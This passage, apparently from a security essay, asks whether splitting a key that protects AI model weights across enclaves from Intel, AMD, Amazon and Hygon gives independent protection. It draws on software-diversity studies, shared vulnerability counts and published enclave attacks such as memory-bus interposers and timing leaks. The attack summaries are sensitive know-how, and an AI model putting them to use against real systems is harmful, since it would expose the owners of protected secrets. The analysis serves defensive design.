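- If both are weak only on side channels, each falls to 3% of side-channel attacks. If those successes are otherwise unrelated, 0.03% of all attacks work on both.
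- If exactly the same side-channel attacks work on both, the figure is 1%, and the second TEE adds no protection against any single attack.

Average security ratings could not distinguish these cases, because 1% of attacks succeed against each TEE in all of them. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring intrusion detectors separately against each type of attack. The same breakdown for TEEs would help the owner of a split key, who can't tell Intel how to design a chip but can choose TEEs with different known weaknesses. The last two cases show that even a breakdown by type may be too coarse.

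Whether mixing vendors helps also depends on the threshold. Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make a system less safe when any two failures out of three are enough to defeat it. Suppose there are three equally common attacks: one works on vendors A and B, one on B and C, and one on A and C. Each vendor is vulnerable to two of the three attacks, but a 2-of-3 secret spread across all three vendors is vulnerable to every one, so it is less safe than a secret kept whole in a single TEE. A 3-of-3 secret survives any one of these attacks, but a thief who has two of them can take all the shares.

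All of these figures assume that attacks arrive with fixed frequencies, as inputs do in the software models. The weather and the pilot largely determine how often a flight control program receives a difficult input, but attackers choose the inputs to a TEE and have a strong incentive to look for difficult ones.

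## Whether evidence about accidental failure applies to attackers

Knight and Leveson drew their million inputs at random, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that cause a failure. An input that breaks an enclave may be so rare that no ordinary customer would ever send it, but an attacker needs only one. Figures from the software experiments are therefore of doubtful use for judging a split key, and some people in security doubt that probability belongs in the subject at all.

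*Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation* (Verissimo, Correia and colleagues) warns that an attacker can make several components fail together on purpose, which "makes probabilistic assumptions risky". *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* (Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues, 2006) accepts independence as a reasonable assumption for accidents, because good components seldom fail by accident. But a designer can't rule out a coordinated attack on several components. Both papers still recommend diversity. The more radical objection is that chance plays no part in a deliberate attack, because success depends only on whether the attacker has a working exploit.

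### Uncertainty about a deliberate attack

Littlewood and Strigini replied to this objection in 2004. They had heard a similar one twenty years earlier, when engineers said that software failures were "systematic" and so probability didn't apply to them. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but its operator still sees failures at unpredictable times because nobody knows which faults the program contains or when the next bad input will arrive. Similarly, a system's owner can know that attacks are deliberate and still be unable to predict when the next one will succeed, because the owner is unsure about the attacker, who is in turn unsure about the system.

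Probability in this sense is a degree of belief, not a frequency measured by repeating the attack. Littlewood and Strigini apply it mainly to new kinds of break-in. Once attackers know of a hole, they may use it intensively until someone closes it, so later intrusions follow a different pattern. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating, for example, the time to the first successful intrusion. They also ask what people mean when they call a system "sufficiently secure" without using probabilities.

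The reply is weakest for a government attacking a single target, such as the weights of a leading AI model. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but Littlewood and Strigini concede that statistical extrapolation is "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments. The owner of the weights can still have a degree of belief, but two sensible owners could differ by a factor of a hundred, and they are unlikely to get data that would settle the disagreement. Nobody could justify a figure like one in a billion for such an attacker.

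Probability can still help to compare designs, because some conclusions hold for a wide range of numbers. One is that uncertainty about the attacker makes failures dependent. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a very capable team is after the key. That team would have a 50% chance of breaking any given TEE in each rekeying period, while the usual attackers would break it once in 1,000 periods. Suppose also that the TEEs fail independently against each type of attacker.

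| Where the key is | Chance of exposure per period | Figure from multiplying average rates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one TEE | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Split 2-of-3 | 5.0% | 0.75% |
| Split 3-of-3 | 1.25% | 0.013% |

The 2-of-3 scheme adds almost no protection here, because a team with even odds against each TEE also has even odds of breaking at least two of three. The mathematics is Eckhardt and Lee's, with attackers who vary in skill instead of inputs that vary in difficulty. The percentages are invented, but whenever a more skilled attacker is more likely to break each TEE, uncertainty about the attacker's skill raises the joint probability above the product of the separate probabilities, even if the TEEs have no flaw in common.

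### From failing inputs to working exploits

For a split key, an attacker having a working exploit should count as a failure, however rarely ordinary use would trigger the underlying fault. Random testing would almost never have found some of the faults in the 1986 programs, but an attacker who found one by reading the code could trigger it at will. That fault would be as useful to the attacker as one that random tests hit every day.

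In the 1986 data, 21 of the 27 programs failed at least once, so an attacker who knew all their faults could defeat 78% of them. In 36 of the 162 pairs of a Virginia program and an Irvine program (22%), both programs failed on at least one of the same inputs, so an attacker could defeat both with a single input. But an attacker collecting shares can use a different input against each program, which would defeat both programs in the 90 pairs (56%) where each has a known fault.

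Under random inputs, requiring two programs to fail made failure 54 times rarer. Against an attacker who knows the faults, the same requirement only reduces the share of successful attacks from 78% to 56%. Even 56% may be too low, because a million random inputs could have missed some faults. However, real attackers have to find the faults first, so the benefit of a second design depends on how much work it adds for them.

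### What a second target costs the attacker

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) model this extra work in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*. They studied an industrial motor controller that sends each sensor reading over three encrypted channels and takes a majority vote. An attacker with one channel's key can read that channel's messages, and an attacker with two keys can forge a majority and cause an accident. The keys never change, so the attacker can record some messages and work on them for years.

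Modern encryption has too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all. Gashi and colleagues suppose that some weakness, such as a predictable way of choosing keys, has reduced the number to *T*. If the attacker can try *t* of them, the chance of finding one key is *τ* = *t*/*T*.

When the channels have different keys, the attacker does best to work on one until it gives way and then move to the next. Each wrong guess rules out a key on that channel, which makes the next guess there more likely to succeed than a first guess elsewhere. If the first key takes an effort of *r*, an effort of *τ* − *r* is left for the second. Adding up over all possible values of *r* gives, for *τ* up to 1:

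P(two keys) ≈ ∫₀^*τ* (*τ* − *r*) d*r* = *τ*²/2

For three keys, the corresponding result is *τ*³/6. The table gives the extra effort the attacker needs under this model, compared with a single key.

| Chance of success the attacker will accept | Effort for two keys | Effort for three keys |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 times | about 25 times |
| 20% | about 3 times | about 5 times |
| 100% | twice | 3 times |

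Different keys therefore help most when each one is hard to find and the attacker is willing to try despite a small chance of success. They add little to weak protection, and a government that can finish both searches only has to do twice the work.

In one respect this attacker is less dangerous than accidents. An accidental hazard can reach all three channels at once, and under the usual formula the probability that at least two fail is about 3*τ*². That is six times the attacker's *τ*²/2, because the attacker cannot use the same hour of effort on two channels. A government that could give each TEE its own full-size team would not have this disadvantage.

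Gashi and colleagues assume that finding the first key does not help with finding the second, and they note that this could be wrong. The assumption seems particularly doubtful for TEEs, because a team that has extracted a secret from one processor by measuring its power use already has the equipment and some practice when it turns to another. If this made the second search five times as fast, an attacker with a 20% chance against one target would have a 10% chance against two, instead of 2%.

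### When more suppliers mean more exposure

The second scenario in the 2016 study involves flaws that an attacker knows about and the buyer does not. Someone may have planted them in the supply chain, or found an accidental flaw and sold it. A flawed product gives way almost at once, so effort no longer matters. If a fraction *q* of the products on the market have such a flaw, and the buyer chooses blindly from a large market, the risks are:

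| Share of flawed products, *q* | One product used throughout: *q* | Three products, at least one flawed: 1 − (1 − *q*)³ | Three products, at least two flawed: 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | Three products, all flawed: *q*³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 22% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |

The last two columns apply to keys split 2-of-3 and 3-of-3. Once more than half the products are flawed, a 2-of-3 split is worse than relying on one product. The market for TEEs is small, which changes the figures. If exactly one of five products is flawed, a buyer who picks three has a 60% chance of including it but no chance of including two flawed ones.

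The "at least one flawed" column applies to any secret that every product handles in full. In the motor controller, that secret is the content of the messages, and for an AI company it could be the decrypted weights. Splitting the key across three vendors makes the key harder to steal, but running the model on three vendors' machines gives a thief three places to steal the weights.

Using two products can be worse than using one. If two of the three channels use the same product, the risk of losing a majority is still *q*, but the risk of losing at least one channel rises from *q* to 2*q* − *q*². A 2-of-3 key spread over only Intel and AMD has the same problem, because one vendor's enclaves must hold two shares.

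For the motor controller, Gashi and colleagues weigh the risks of forged commands and leaked messages by the damage each would cause. When flaws are rare, three products are worth using if forged commands would do more than twice as much damage as leaked messages. If three of seven products are flawed, forged commands would have to do more than eight times as much damage. The formulas do not predict how many products are flawed, or whether flaws in different products share a cause. Gashi and colleagues warn that flaws in different products may well arise, and be discovered, in related ways.

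### Flaws shared by operating systems

The largest count of shared flaws covers 11 server operating systems from the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) used reports from 1994 to 2011 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. After removing vague, disputed and duplicate entries, they had 2,270 vulnerabilities.

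Their strictest count leaves out bundled applications and includes only vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over a network. On this count, 130 vulnerabilities affected exactly two of the systems, 43 affected three, four affected four, two affected five and one affected six. About a third of the 55 possible pairs of systems had no vulnerabilities in common.

Three quarters of the overlaps between pairs were within a single family. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 shared 85 flaws, more than half of the 138 in Windows 2003. OpenBSD had 62 flaws and shared only three of them with any version of Windows. All three were in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and let an attacker disrupt the machine. Garcia and colleagues note that such flaws do not compromise the confidentiality of data, so these three would not have revealed a share of a key.

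That is encouraging for a buyer who mixes vendors, but the database is not a reliable record of what products share. Whoever files a report may not have checked every system listed, or may have left out others that have the same flaw. For example, Red Hat acknowledged on its website that some of its releases also had the TCP flaw that affected six systems, but the database did not list Red Hat. Researchers also give popular products more attention, so a flaw known in Windows may also exist, undiscovered, in a system that few people study. Omitted and undiscovered flaws hide real overlaps, but a listing that nobody checked can create a false one, so Garcia and colleagues cannot say whether their counts make diversity look better or worse than it is. The database also doesn't include working exploits, and a shared flaw may need a different exploit on each system, which would make it less dangerous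 than it looks.

Damir Rajnovic's count, cited by Garcia and colleagues, is less reassuring. Of 2,356 vulnerability notes published by US-CERT, a government response team, 21% described vulnerabilities that affected more than one vendor. His count covers all kinds of software, and the National Vulnerability Database recorded about 18 times as many vulnerabilities over the same period. US-CERT may also have been more likely to write a note when several vendors had to coordinate a fix, which would inflate the percentage.

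None of these databases contains the exploits that governments find and keep secret, so there is hardly any public evidence on overlap for the attacker who matters most to the owner of valuable weights.

### Testing one product's bugs on another

Database servers allow a better test, because many bug reports include a script that triggers the bug. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) collected 181 reports on Oracle, Microsoft SQL Server, PostgreSQL and Interbase for the four-product comparison mentioned earlier, *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*. Nobody had reported any of these bugs for more than one product. But when they translated the scripts and ran them on the other products where possible, two servers failed on the same script in 12 cases. In four of these, both servers gave the same wrong result without an error message.

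Reading the reports alone would have revealed no overlap. The actual overlap is still low, given that 111 of the scripts could run on at least two products. A second round, with 92 reports for newer releases of the two open-source products, produced five more coincident failures. Different releases of the same product overlapped far more. PostgreSQL 7.0 and 7.2 shared 35 of the 93 bugs that affected either release.

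In one of the coincident failures, PostgreSQL and Firebird, the successor to Interbase, both mishandled a rule that no two rows may have the same value. Asked to add 2 to the values 0, 1 and 2, they changed the 0 to a 2, found that a 2 already existed, and refused to continue. Both servers checked the rule after each row, when they should have waited until the end, when the values would have been 2, 3 and 4, with no duplicates. This looks like the kind of mistake that Knight and Leveson described, in which separate teams make errors at the same difficult step.

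Users report crashes more readily than subtle wrong answers, which are the failures a second product helps with most. Gashi and colleagues therefore think the bug reports may understate the value of diversity for reliability. It is less clear that this applies to security, because users found these bugs by accident and an attacker would look for different ones.

### The same timing leak in separately made products

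Cryptographic hardware and software provide the clearest case of different developers making the same security mistake. Many products sign data with the ECDSA method, which needs a new secret random number for every signature. A common way to speed up the calculation is to skip any zeros at the start of that number, so shorter numbers take less time. An attacker who times many signatures can pick out the ones with short numbers and work out the private key from them using a mathematical technique called lattice reduction.

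*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues) found leaks of this kind in two trusted platform modules (TPMs), which keep a computer's cryptographic keys away from the rest of its software. One was an Intel TPM built into firmware, and the other a separate hardware chip. The Intel TPM revealed the length of the number in steps of four bits and the chip in steps of one bit, which suggests that the developers wrote different code with the same weakness.

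In *Minerva*, Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues (2020) found the leak in an Atmel smartcard chip that had a US government security certification and in five cryptographic libraries, including the one in Oracle's Java. Recovering a key took about 1,200 signatures from a library or 2,100 from a card. According to the research group's page on the attack, CRoCS's *Minerva*, the team used an ordinary card reader and a laptop, and the calculation took a few minutes once they had the signatures.

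Some apparent repetitions were a single mistake in shared code. CIRCL's *CVE-2019-15809*, an entry in a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists affected cards under four brand names. They all used the same Atmel library, which had a "fast" signing function and a "secure" one, and they all called the fast one. The four brands therefore count only once as evidence that separate developers make the same mistake. But splitting a key across them would have given no protection from the leak, so a buyer needs to know about reused code however the mistake arose.

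These studies don't provide a rate, because researchers publish the leaks they find and say less about the products that pass, but they show that an attack can transfer between products that share no code. The attacker still has to collect new measurements from each product, but the mathematics and much of the software are the same, so in the effort model the second search is much faster than the first.

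### Which lessons apply to enclaves

The gains in the software experiments do not carry over to enclaves. They depend on how often random inputs reach each fault, but an attacker can trigger a fault deliberately, however rarely random inputs would reach it. For the same reason, a long period of trouble-free use is weak evidence of how well an enclave would withstand a determined attack.

The warning against multiplying failure rates does apply to attackers, and it is probably more important in security. Failures can coincide because every designer finds the same parts of the problem hard, and also because attackers can use the same skills, money and equipment against several targets. The best response is to make each TEE strong, since a second target adds most to the attacker's work when the first is already difficult.

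TEE vendors still have the advantage of not working from a common specification, which makes operating systems a closer parallel than the experimental programs. Microsoft and the OpenBSD developers did not follow a common design either, and their systems shared few flaws.

But those few flaws were all in code for a protocol that both systems had to support. The ECDSA leak also appeared where different developers had to do the same calculation, although the method did not require them to do it in a way that leaked. Enclaves share such tasks even when they share no code. Every TEE signs its attestation reports, for example, so two vendors who had never seen each other's designs could both leak their signing keys through the time a signature takes.

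## What enclaves from different vendors have in common

Intel, AMD and Amazon use some of the same suppliers, follow the same industry standards and sell to the same cloud customers, although they did not work from a common specification. Anything they have in common could cause their enclaves to fail together. For each common factor, the owner of a split key needs to know which vendors it affects and how many key shares a thief could reach through one flaw in it.

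### Memory modules and memory encryption

Intel, AMD and Amazon servers all use memory modules built to the same standards, DDR4 and its successor DDR5. The modules plug into slots outside the processor, so someone who opens the machine can fit a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its slot. Memory encryption is the main obstacle to anyone who does this.

Intel and AMD both encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS. *YAVIN* (2026), a paper on secure processing inside memory chips, notes that AES-XTS keeps data confidential but does not protect it against tampering or the replay of old data. Two properties of the vendors' designs help an attacker:

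- The encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who cannot decrypt anything can still recognise a value when it comes back.
- The encryption provides no freshness. The processor can't tell whether the data it reads is the latest version, and an old ciphertext still decrypts normally.

Researchers published three attacks on these weaknesses in the autumn of 2025. WireTap, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke Intel SGX on machines with DDR4 memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the team extracted an SGX attestation key using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000.

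Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven, broke both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4. The Hacker News (2025) describes a device, costing about $50, that redirects memory accesses so that an attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The same team had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with BadRAM, using equipment that SecurityWeek priced at $10. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but the KU Leuven researchers say Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

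TEE.fail, by the researchers behind WireTap, extended that attack to DDR5 and to more products. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report three main results:

- On Intel, they extracted a key that let them forge attestation reports for both SGX and TDX. The key came from a machine that Intel's own attestation service rated as fully up to date.
- On AMD, they extracted signing keys from software running inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but this does not hide them from a device on the memory bus.
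- On Nvidia, they did not break the GPU. They combined a forged TDX report with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, and could then run AI workloads with no TEE protection while appearing to have it.

Nvidia's confidential mode works together with a TEE on the machine's main processor, so it inherits that processor's weaknesses. An Nvidia GPU is therefore not a separate trust domain in which to keep a third share.

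DDR5 made the address tricks of the earlier attacks impractical, and for about a year there was no cheap way to tamper with DDR5 memory in a TEE. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented another way to exploit the missing freshness. A device built from $159 of parts drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. It works against AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and the server version of Intel SGX. On TDX, the researchers could read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. TDX's optional stronger integrity mode would not have prevented the forgery.

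The history of these attacks fits the previous section's concern that a second target can take an attacker much less effort than the first. The KU Leuven researchers followed an attack on AMD in 2024 with one on both vendors in 2025, and several of them worked on DDRop.

Intel and AMD probably made the same choice because they faced the same demand. Chuang and colleagues explain that SGX on personal computers had stronger memory protection, but for at most 512 MB. Intel gave it up on servers to protect as much as 1 TB. AMD sells to the same cloud companies and made a similar compromise. The vendors had no common specification, but their customers' requirements had some of the same effect.

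### Physical access and the vendors' position

All of these attacks require physical access to the machine, and TEE.fail and DDRop also assume that the attacker controls its operating system or hypervisor. The physical step can be quick. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and an attacker who has installed a DDRop device can do the rest in software.

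Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out of scope. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD plans no mitigations. This may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but less so for one who bought the technology as protection against that company.

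The lack of a fix undermines one of the arguments for SVR3's split key, that vendors patch vulnerabilities quickly. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions). Intel and AMD machines will therefore both remain vulnerable until their owners replace them. Rekeying also helps little while the interposer stays in the machine.

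SVR3's protection against interposers comes mostly from using three cloud companies, and much less from using different chips. A thief would need access to both Microsoft's machines and Google's, and the published attacks do not cover Amazon's Nitro. But an AI company that kept Intel and AMD machines in the same data centre would lose this protection, because one technician could reach both. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention that law enforcement or a government could compel access. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all American companies, so one government might be able to compel all three.

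A thief who can forge attestation may not even need to enter the building where the enclaves run. The thief can buy a server of the right type, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. This does not reveal a share already inside another enclave, but a forged report may be enough to get a copy if the enclaves in a trust domain copy their share to any new server that passes attestation. According to Chuang and colleagues, some operators have begun to check that a TEE is physically in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors they know to be in one.

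### Speculation, caches and voltage

Fast server processors rely on speculative execution and shared caches, and the Spectre attacks of 2018 showed that these features could leak data on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. But the weakness the vendors share is usually a general one, and an attacker needs different tools to exploit it on each processor.

*TDXRay* (2026) traced which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine was using, entirely in software. The researchers warned companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI services, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their measuring techniques depend on Intel features and would not run on AMD. However, AMD's notice, also titled *TDXRay*, places the techniques among known side channels that are out of scope, and does not claim that SEV-SNP prevents this kind of attack. Intel's notice of the same title (2026) similarly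 leaves the defence to the software inside the enclave.

The same general weakness can also appear in different vendors' processors years apart. In 2019 researchers found that a type of attack called microarchitectural data sampling could leak data left in Intel processors' internal buffers. AMD said at the time that its processors were not affected. *SKYFALL* (2026) uses the same name for an attack that exploits how AMD processors predict where data sits in the cache. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, although it had changed the machine's software to pause at the right moment.

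The seven-year gap is between publications, and the discoveries may have been closer together. Skyfall exploits the design of processors already in use, so an attacker could have found the leak earlier and kept it secret. A long gap between discoveries would help an owner who rekeys, since a thief needs both shares within one period.

Attackers have also used voltage against both Intel's and AMD's chips. To argue that TEEs have different weaknesses, Xu and colleagues list past attacks that include Plundervolt, which caused errors in SGX by lowering the processor's voltage, and a fault injection attack on AMD's security processor. Neither attack would work unchanged on the other vendor's chip, but a team that had built one could use some of what it learned to build the other.

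### Firmware and guest operating systems

Intel and AMD servers generally start up with firmware that follows the UEFI standard, and motherboard makers supply much of it. Both vendors tell users that they don't have to trust this firmware, so a flaw in it alone should not expose an enclave. An attacker who controls the firmware still has to get past the vendor's own checks, which differ between the two. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) explain in *FABRICKED* that Intel supplies signed code for each type of motherboard, while AMD gives motherboard makers more freedom and then has a security processor inside the chip check the result. They found that AMD's check was incomplete, and that malicious firmware could stop SEV-SNP from setting up its memory protection properly.

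The operating system inside the enclave is a more direct common cause. *StackWarp* (2026) notes that cloud companies market both SEV-SNP and TDX as a way to run unmodified operating systems. In practice this usually means Linux, whose developers originally assumed that the hypervisor was trustworthy. The Heckler attack of 2024 exploited this assumption on both products. It used interrupts, which are signals that normally report an event such as an error or the arrival of data. A hostile hypervisor sent interrupts to the virtual machine, and the software's ordinary response let the attacker bypass login checks.

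A TDX machine and an SEV-SNP machine may run the same copy of Linux, but an SGX enclave doesn't contain a complete operating system. SGX and SEV-SNP are therefore a better pair than TDX and SEV-SNP in this respect, although SGX is older.

### Signatures and attestation protocols

Intel, AMD and Amazon all sign their attestation reports with ECDSA. Separately developed products have had the same timing leak in their implementations of it. A mathematical weakness in ECDSA would be worse, because careful implementation would not help. If it let an attacker calculate private keys from public ones, the attacker could forge reports from all three vendors without access to any of their machines.

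In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any TEE uses the affected ones. But the announcement makes it harder to dismiss a shared algorithm as a merely theoretical common cause of failure.

The threshold scheme would remain secure after such a discovery. Shamir's secret sharing does not depend on any calculation being hard, so a thief with too few shares would still learn nothing about the secret. The shares would be at risk during delivery, because the owner might send all of them to impostors with forged reports or over connections whose encryption the thief could break.

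The protocols that connect users to enclaves can fail even when the algorithms are sound. One such protocol, attested TLS, combines attestation with the encryption used for secure websites. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. None prevented a relay attack, in which the user checks a genuine enclave's report but sends data to a compromised machine. The flaw affects Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp, among others.

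Attested TLS is a layer above the chips, so mixing vendors does not protect against a flaw in it. An owner who sent every share over attested TLS could lose them all to the same flaw, though a thief would have to divert each connection.

### Factories and suppliers

Competing vendors also depend on the same manufacturers. TSMC in Taiwan makes AMD's and Nvidia's processors and Amazon's Graviton processors, while Intel makes the cores of its server processors itself. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all server memory chips. Someone able to alter designs inside a TSMC factory could in principle weaken AMD, Nvidia and Graviton chips, but not the cores Intel makes itself.

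There is no well-known public case of a factory sabotaging a TEE, and a saboteur who wanted a model's key would have easier options. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant interposers, or swap in modified memory modules, while equipment is being shipped to a data centre. A supplier that delivers memory to several cloud companies could attack all of them this way.

Different vendors may also use cores designed by the same company. Schlüter and colleagues identify AMD's security processor, which controls SEV-SNP, as a Cortex-A5, a small core designed by Arm. Amazon's Graviton also uses Arm cores. A buyer who compared only the names AMD and Amazon would miss this connection, although the cores are so different that a common bug seems unlikely.

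### Different names on related designs

SGX and TDX isolate different things, but they depend on the same attestation machinery. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues explain in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) that an SGX enclave signs the reports that TDX machines present to remote users. Chuang and colleagues trace trust in both products to a single enclave that Intel signs, which is why one stolen key was enough to forge reports for both.

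An owner who put one share in SGX and another in TDX would therefore have two nominal trust domains with a common cause of failure. Two of the three enclave types that TeeDAO's prototype supports are Intel's. SGX and TDX do differ in some ways, though. Swidowski and colleagues, who reviewed TDX for Google with Intel's help, found a vulnerability in firmware that SGX enclaves do not use. It let a hypervisor take over a TDX virtual machine completely.

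TeeDAO's third type, Hygon's CSV, is related to AMD's design. AMD licensed its first Zen processor design to a Chinese joint venture in 2016, and Hygon's early server processors came from it. A Hygon developer, wojiaohanliyang (2024), in *2nd patchset for CSV3*, describes how the technology has changed:

| Hygon technology | What it added | Relation to AMD |
|---|---|---|
| CSV1 | memory encryption | interface compatible with AMD's original SEV |
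| CSV2 | encryption of the virtual machine's processor state | interface compatible with AMD's SEV-ES, the second version |
| CSV3 | isolation that blocks the host from reading or writing the virtual machine's memory | builds on CSV1 and CSV2 with Hygon's own isolation |

Hygon also encrypts memory with SM4, a Chinese standard, while AMD uses AES. openEuler, a Chinese Linux project, says CSV3's isolation hardware blocks all outside access to a virtual machine's private memory. Recent flaws in how AMD sets up SEV-SNP are therefore less likely to apply to CSV3.

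Flaws in AMD's original Zen core could well apply to Hygon's chips, at least the older ones. One candidate is StackWarp, in which a hypervisor manipulates the part of the processor that speeds up a program's handling of temporary data. *StackWarp* (2026), from CISPA, the German research centre that found the flaw, lists AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. Hygon's relationship with AMD does not prove that its chips have the flaw, since Hygon may have changed the relevant part, but it is a good reason to test them before assuming that the two vendors' enclaves fail independently.

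Nitro uses Amazon's hypervisor and custom hardware to set aside part of an ordinary virtual server for the enclave, and it runs on machines with Intel, AMD or Graviton processors. A Nitro enclave on an AMD machine does not rely on AMD's security processor for isolation, so most flaws in SEV-SNP would not affect it. But it runs on AMD's cores, and a leak in those could affect both Nitro and SEV-SNP enclaves. An owner who already has shares on Intel and AMD would do better to choose a Graviton machine for the third.

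### Attacks on a single vendor

Most of the recent attacks on TEEs worked against only one vendor, and AMD has had the most in 2026. Three of the AMD attacks exploit the internal network that connects the parts of the processor: Fabricked, BreakFAST (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, *BREAKFAST*, 2026) and Mior, which became public in November. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, describes redirecting the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. AMD's checks then pass even though important protections are missing. The Hacker News reports that the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. It let the team read and change a virtual machine's memory, and they also forged attestation reports.

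None of this would have exposed an Intel or Graviton share. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the theft of the root attestation secret from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, and that theft would not have exposed one either. AMD had designed its attestation keys so that a break in old firmware would not compromise newer versions, but anyone with the underlying secret can forge a report for any version.

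The table gives a sample of attacks since 2023. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes TDXdown, Heckler, the microcode flaw and the 2023 entries. It lists Heckler under TDX only, but the attack also worked on AMD.

| Published | Attack | Vendor | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Downfall | Intel | speculative execution |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | AMD | hypervisor could discard recent writes from the cache |
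| 2024 | TDXdown | Intel | gap in a defence against running a program one step at a time |
| 2024 | Heckler | both | guest software trusted the hypervisor's interrupts |
| Late 2024 | BadRAM | AMD | memory module gave false information about itself |
| February 2025 | Microcode flaw | AMD | weak check of signatures on processor updates |
| Autumn 2025 | WireTap | Intel | deterministic memory encryption |
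| Autumn 2025 | Battering RAM | both | no freshness |
| October 2025 | RMPocalypse | AMD | gap in memory protection during start-up |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | both | deterministic memory encryption |
| January 2026 | StackWarp | AMD | undocumented control over part of the processor core |
| February 2026 | Flaw from Google's review | Intel | error in TDX firmware |
| April 2026 | TDXRay | Intel | memory use visible through shared hardware |
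| May 2026 | Theft of the attestation secret | AMD | flaws in start-up code and in the protection of stored secrets |
| 2026 | BreakFAST | AMD | internal network |
| 2026 | Fabricked | AMD | internal network |
| September 2026 | DDRop | both | no freshness |
| November 2026 | Mior | AMD | internal network |
| November 2026 | Skyfall | AMD | cache prediction |

Five of these 19 attacks worked on Intel alone, ten on AMD alone and four on both. It is tempting to turn those counts into a correlation coefficient, which would run from −1 (attacks that work on one vendor never work on the other) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (they always work on both). For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual formula is:

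φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of attacks that worked on both vendors (4), *b* the number that worked only on Intel (5), *c* the number that worked only on AMD (10), and *d* the number that attackers tried and that worked on neither. Nobody knows *d*, because researchers rarely publish failures, and the answer depends on it almost entirely:

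| Attacks that failed on both vendors, *d* | Correlation, φ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.63 |
| 12 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.29 |

The same 19 attacks are therefore compatible with a strong negative correlation, no correlation or a moderate positive one. Even a reliable value of *d* would not be enough to determine the correlation, because the formula assumes that someone tried every attack on both vendors. WireTap counts as an attack on Intel alone, but the same researchers' next attack exploited the same weakness and also worked on AMD.

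Researchers' choice of targets also distorts the counts. Schlüter and colleagues first tried to examine Intel's equivalent of the mechanism they broke on AMD, but gave up because Intel's checks are secret. They turned to AMD, which had published documentation and some source code. The same group at ETH Zurich then produced more attacks on the same part of AMD's processors. AMD's list may be long because its chips are easier to study, not because they are weaker. Google had Intel's source code and help when it found its TDX flaw. Researchers cannot buy a Nitro server and take it apart, so its absence from the table is little evidence that it is secure.

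Publication dates are also a poor guide to when a vendor was vulnerable. In a 2021 security bulletin, AMD mentioned the first flaw that Shen and Qin used but gave no technical details, and nobody published a working attack until 2026. Mior became public in mid-November 2026, but AMD did not plan to send server makers the necessary platform firmware until December. A count of attacks per year would miss both periods of vulnerability.

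Three of the four attacks in the table that worked on both vendors used a device on the memory bus, where Intel and AMD had made the same choice about encryption. The fourth, Heckler, was a software attack that worked on both because both were running the same kind of guest software. Most of the single-vendor attacks also ran in software, but they exploited something that Intel or AMD had built for itself. Mixing vendors therefore probably protects better against a remote attacker who has taken over the cloud company's software than against an insider who can open the machines.

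## Running the same program in every enclave

Enclaves that hold shares of a split key must accept messages from outside, and most designs run the same program in all of them. One bug in that program can let a remote attacker expose every share without breaking any vendor's hardware, whatever mix of processors the owner has chosen.

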